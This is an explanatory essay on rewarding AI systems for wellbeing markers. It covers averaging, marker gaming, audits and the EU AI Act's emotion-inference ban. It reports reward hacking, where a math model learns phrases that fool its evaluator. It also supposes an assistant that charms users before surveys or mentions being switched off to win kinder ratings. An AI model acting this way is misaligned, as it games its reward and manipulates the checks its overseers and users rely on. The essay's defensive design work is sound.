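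### What averaging five markers buys

Suppose that five markers each have a correlation of 0.3 with wellbeing. On scales where everything has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each marker *Mᵢ* combines wellbeing *W* with an error *Eᵢ*, which stands for everything else that moves the marker:

*Mᵢ* = 0.3*W* + 0.954*Eᵢ*

The 0.954 is √(1 − 0.3²). If the five errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average, while the wellbeing part stays the same size. The variance of the average is 0.09 + 0.91/5 = 0.272, so its standard deviation is 0.522 and its correlation with wellbeing is 0.3/0.522, or about 0.58. Averaging twenty such markers would raise the correlation to about 0.82. This is a large gain for little extra effort if a researcher only wants to estimate how people feel.

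Suppose the system uses the cradle to add 10,000 false steps to someone's daily count. If that count normally has a standard deviation of about 2,000, the marker's error rises by roughly five standard deviations. The five-marker average rises by 5 × 0.954/5 = 0.954, which is 1.8 of its own standard deviations. Wellbeing hasn't changed, but anyone relying on the usual correlation would expect it to have improved by about one standard deviation (0.58 × 1.8).

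Averaging the markers divides the effect of a trick that moves only one of them by the number of markers. This is enough against weak tricks, but a system that can push one marker far enough can make up for the division.

### When the markers share their errors

Independence is a strong assumption, and anyone with the data can check it. If the errors are independent, any two of these markers should correlate with each other at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A higher figure means something besides wellbeing moves them together, such as age, fitness, a fever or a bad night's sleep. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the five-marker average correlates with wellbeing at 0.43 instead of 0.58, and adding more markers cannot raise it above 0.50.

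Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a similar result about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. If the errors of many reward models cancel out on average, training on their mean score approaches the result of training on a perfect score, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* models. If the reward models share a mistake, averaging does not remove it.

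The same work shows how training can amplify a small scoring error. In the optimal solution to its training problem, the model's original probability of giving an answer is multiplied by e^(*r*/λ), up to a constant factor, where *r* is the answer's score and λ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the model's original behavior. If two answers are equally good but one scores a point too high, training at λ = 1 multiplies the overrated answer's probability relative to the other's by 2.7. Lowering λ gives the model more freedom to change but also amplifies the same error, raising the factor to 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and 148 at λ = 0.2.

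*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that combining evaluators can fail when they share a weakness. The researchers trained a small language model on school math problems and rewarded it when an evaluator, also a language model, judged its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found empty reasoning that most of them endorsed.

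*Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already reported that combining reward models reduces this kind of gaming without eliminating it. Math answers are very different from moods, but both experiments involved real optimizers, which most research on affect markers does not.

### Drugs that move several markers at once

An action that raises all five errors by one standard deviation each raises their average by 1.8 of the average's own standard deviations, as much as raising one marker's error by five standard deviations would. So small pushes in the same direction are enough to shift the average this far, and drugs that act throughout the brain and body are an obvious way to produce them.

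#### Sedatives

Benzodiazepines such as alprazolam and diazepam calm people and help them sleep. Elisabeth Fries and colleagues (2006) found that alprazolam reduced healthy men's cortisol response to the Trier stress test. A sedated person's phone will probably also lie still for longer, which software may record as better sleep. But heart-rate variability can fall. Bryon Adinoff and colleagues (1992) found that intravenous diazepam reduced the vagus nerve's influence on the heart. A composite that included variability would therefore score the drug somewhat lower than one that left variability out.

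These drugs do relieve anxiety in the short term, so the better readings partly reflect a real benefit. But they can also cause drowsiness and poor memory, and their effect on sleep often weakens within weeks. People who stop suddenly may have worse anxiety and insomnia than before they started. A system that compared the first week of use with the week before would detect mostly the benefit.

#### Opioids

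In an experiment by Anya Bershad and colleagues (2015), 48 healthy adults took either a low dose of the opioid buprenorphine or a placebo before a stress test. Those who took buprenorphine had a smaller cortisol response and found the task less threatening than those who took the placebo. This is direct evidence that an opioid can improve a marker and one aspect of experience together, at least in the short term.

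People differ in whether they enjoy opioids. Louis Lasagna, John von Felsinger and Henry Beecher (1955) gave several drugs to healthy volunteers, who mostly found morphine and heroin unpleasant. Former addicts tended to like morphine. Jeffrey Scherrer and colleagues (2016) studied longer use in the records of three American health systems. They found that patients who took prescribed opioids for more than 90 days were more likely to develop depression than those who stopped within a month. Patients with longer prescriptions may have had worse pain, which could explain part of the difference.

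Opioids also slow breathing, and slow breathing widens the swings in heart rate. It isn't clear how much this raises variability scores in practice, but the same slowing of breathing makes an overdose fatal.

#### Stimulants

Amphetamine makes many people more talkative, active and cheerful, so voice, word and movement scores could all improve. Lasagna and his colleagues found that healthy volunteers enjoyed it more often than the other drugs tested. However, stimulants also raise the heart rate and shorten sleep, and some raise cortisol. Averaging the behavioral scores with enough bodily markers would give the system less reason to recommend stimulants, as supporters of averaging hope.

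MDMA's effect on mood in the following days is less certain. Valerie Curran and Ross Travill (1997) followed 12 people who took MDMA on a Saturday night and 12 who drank only alcohol. The MDMA group's mood was good the next day and low by midweek. But the study did not assign the drug at random, and a night of dancing without sleep may explain part of the drop. Ben Sessa and colleagues (2021) found no such drop in 14 patients who took MDMA in a clinic during treatment for alcohol problems.

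#### Emotional blunting

Some people who take common antidepressants report feeling little, good or bad. Guy Goodwin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 669 patients, and 46% reported some of this emotional blunting. Depression itself can flatten feelings, so the survey can't show how much of the blunting the drugs caused. Christelle Langley and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by giving 66 healthy volunteers either the antidepressant escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. In a learning task, the escitalopram group responded less to feedback about right and wrong choices. This result fits patients' accounts, although the task measured learning rather than feeling.

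Blunting can look like improvement in a composite because cortisol, frowns and angry words mostly measure distress. Suppose a treatment halves every feeling on a scale from −5 to +5. A depressed patient whose moments average −2 will move up to −1, while a contented person whose moments average +2 will drop to +1. Both may frown half as often, so a system that counts frowns will record the same improvement for both. Adding markers of pleasure, such as laughter, or asking people how they feel would help to tell the two cases apart.

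For all these drugs, the evidence that an optimizer's composite would improve while experience worsened is indirect at best. Each experiment measured only one or two markers, usually for a few hours, and nobody appears to have recorded all five markers alongside months of experience sampling.

### What the repairs cost

A designer can change how the markers combine, for example by capping each marker at two standard deviations above a person's norm, or by scoring people by their weakest marker so that a high smile score cannot make up for a low voice score. The table below compares the rules under the same assumptions as before, with independent errors. Its last two columns show how many of its own standard deviations the score rises when wellbeing stays the same.

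| Scoring rule | Correlation with wellbeing | One marker's error pushed up by 5 | All five errors pushed up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.58 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average with each marker capped at +2 | 0.57 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Weakest marker only | 0.43 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The cap removes more than half the gain from the cradle. Only about 2% of ordinary readings exceed it, so the score loses little information. But a system that has reached the cap on one marker can start raising another.

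The weakest-marker rule resists single tricks much better, unless the system can see which marker is lowest and push that one. Then it can gain up to 0.9. The rule also makes the score noisier and works badly when one marker is broken. If a contented man's face is stiff from Parkinson's disease, his facial score will be the lowest every day, and the system will work only on the one marker that doesn't reflect how he feels. *Helping or Herding?* also notes that worst-case methods cover the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample of human judgments, but not mistakes built into the models before they were trained on those judgments.

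Neither rule does much about a push on all five markers, as the last column shows. That requires a measure outside the reward.

A third repair is to use markers only as alarms. The system earns nothing for improving them, but an unusually bad reading prompts someone to contact the user. Suppose the alarm flags the worst 5% of 1,000 users. With a single marker that correlates at 0.3 with wellbeing, about 7 of the 50 flagged people will be among the 50 who feel worst. With the five-marker average, about 15 will be, compared with two or three by chance. The five-marker alarm therefore misses 35 people who need help and bothers 35 others, which is tolerable if the response is a friendly phone call and not a prescription. The markers also keep their usual relationship to wellbeing because nobody is rewarded for changing them, though this no longer holds if a manager starts paying staff for a low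 number of alarms.

#### Can a held-out measure stay safe?

The remaining fix is to keep one measure out of the optimization and use it only for checking. The obvious choice is a survey asking people how they feel. A simple app that tries different messages and keeps whichever raises the marker cannot exploit the survey if the results never influence which messages it keeps.

But the results can still influence the choice through the developers. Suppose they test 20 versions of the app on 400 people each and release the one that scores best on the survey. Even if all the versions are equally useless, the winner will score about 0.09 standard deviations above average by luck. That error is small, and testing on new users will reveal it. But if the developers repeat the process for years, they are optimizing the app for survey scores, though more slowly than software would.

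A harder problem is that a system that can plan might influence the survey answers directly. For example, an assistant with access to its user's calendar could learn that a survey arrives every Friday at noon. It could then be especially charming on Friday mornings, or mention that bad scores might get it switched off. A user attached to the assistant would give kinder answers without feeling any better. Information about the survey does no harm if the system has no incentive to influence the answers, or can influence them only by improving people's lives. A stopping rule creates an incentive because a system that is switched off earns no more reward.

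Keeping surveys secret from the system is a poor defense, because they leave traces in emails, calendars and conversations. A designer should assume that the system will find out about them, and should make the answers hard for it to influence. Varying the times and questions helps, as does asking about hours when the system was not in use. An interviewer the system has never encountered can also question some people in person.

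In the math experiment, stopping training when a separate accuracy check began to fall avoided the collapse but left the evaluator as easy to fool as before. Showing the evaluator the true answer in just 1% of problems largely prevented the collapse, even in long training. As a similar compromise, a designer might include a few honest self-reports in the reward and reserve others for checking. The analogy is imperfect because a model may be able to persuade a person to give a different rating, while the correct answer to a math problem is fixed.

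### Auditing a system already in use

A developer who has chosen a composite, capped it and held out a survey still doesn't know which actions the system will take. Prentice's criterion has to hold for each new action, so an audit has to compare people who have the system with people who don't, and repeat the comparison after major updates.

1. The auditors and the company write down the main outcome, the smallest improvement worth having and what they will do about each possible result. They do this before anyone sees data.
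2. They randomly assign consenting users to the system or to the same product with the optimization switched off. The second version still sends messages, but picks them at random, so only the optimization differs. Colleagues affect each other's moods, so in a workplace the auditors should assign whole teams. With teams of 20 whose members' moods correlate at 0.05, that takes about twice as many people (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95).
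3. An independent group, which receives the same fee whatever it finds, runs experience sampling with both groups. Neither the system nor its developers can see individual answers.
4. The auditors compare the marker and the reports, counting everyone in the group to which they were first assigned. They also try to reach people who quit, since the unhappiest users may leave first.
5. Several months later, the independent group repeats the questions. Some users have to remain without the optimization until then, or there will be nobody left to compare with.
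6. The company follows the rule it wrote down in the first step, even if the markers look wonderful.

#### An example with 1,000 users

Suppose a company rewards a phone assistant for raising a score that combines five markers. Auditors will measure experience as each person's average mood over two weeks, on a scale from 0 to 10, and they expect a standard deviation of 1.5 between people. They set the smallest improvement worth having at 0.3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting it reliably requires 2 × (2.8/0.2)² = 392 people in each group. They recruit 500 people per group, of whom 400 finish. The results below are invented.

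| After eight weeks | Optimization on | Optimization off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-marker score, in standard deviations | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average mood, from 0 to 10 | 6.43 | 6.40 | 0.03 (95% interval from −0.18 to 0.24) |

Based on the usual correlation of 0.58, mood should have improved by about 0.8 points when the score rose by 0.90. In the survey, it improved by 0.03, and even the top of the interval is below 0.3. Under the auditors' written rule, the marker has diverged from experience, so the company switches off the optimization. It can keep the assistant if people find it useful. The follow-up should still go ahead, because stopping the optimization may have effects of its own, as stopping sedatives does.

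If the difference had been 0.20 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.41, the audit would have been inconclusive. The company would keep the system at its current size while the auditors recruited more people. The auditors would recommend keeping the optimization only if the whole interval was above zero, the best estimate was at least 0.3, and the benefit was still there months later.

The auditors should not wait eight weeks to check for serious harm, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. With five checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. A stricter threshold fixes this, but the threshold for harm should not be too strict, because a false alarm causes only a short pause, while missing real harm lets it continue for weeks.

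An average can also hide harm to a few people, such as the vulnerable 2% of simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. If 2% of real users each lost two standard deviations of mood, the group average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations, far too little for this audit to detect. Counting people whose mood drops sharply works better, but if 5% of users have such a drop anyway, telling 5% from 7% takes about 2,200 people in each group. In a smaller audit, someone should therefore read the conversations of users whose markers rose while their reported mood fell.

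### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

In the European Union, an employer usually may not build such a system for its staff, because Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Violators can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

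According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy, and a call center may not track its agents' anger by webcam or voice. The call center may track its customers' anger, because the ban protects workers and students, whose employers and schools have power over them. The ban also covers job applicants. Emotion recognition elsewhere is legal but is classed as high-risk under the Act, and other rules against manipulation still apply.

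The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of approved medical devices and help for people with autism, for example. It doesn't cover general wellbeing, so an employer may not rely on it to monitor stress or detect burnout or depression. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. An employer could measure anxiety in someone who works with dangerous chemicals, but could not then use the readings to judge that person's performance. The ban doesn't apply to detecting a pilot's fatigue, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state and not an emotion.

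The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, heartbeats, gait and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. An employer therefore breaks the ban by scoring the mood of staff from their keystrokes but not by scoring it from the words they typed, although data protection law may still forbid the latter. The ban also does not cover a tool that only counts smiles. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that tracks how often its presenters smile at the camera. A smile counter like Aeon's might therefore be lawful as long as nobody used it to infer happiness, even though it would put much the same pressure on employees to smile.

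Other boundaries are unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* asks whether the ban covers a meeting-transcription tool that detects emotions only as a secondary feature, and whether it covers moods as well as emotions. It also notes that EU data protection law defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that can identify a person. If courts adopted that definition, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban.

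Enforcement was still at an early stage in late 2026. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in recorded calls. On May 14, 2026, Italy's authority formally warned Myndoor, a startup whose plug-in inferred employees' stress from workplace chat. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) reports that the authority cited both data protection law and the AI Act but imposed no fine. The plug-in analyzed written messages, and the Commission limits the Act's ban to biometric data, so the case may not show how regulators will apply the ban.

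In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including some in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*). The agency is responsible for enforcing the emotion ban and several others (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis*). No fine under the emotion ban appears to be public.

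Britain has no such ban. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of the people surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centers face constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Union representatives said the scores can change an agent's variable pay by up to 40%. Workers described unexplained drops in their scores and feared losing points for their accents. They were less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it.
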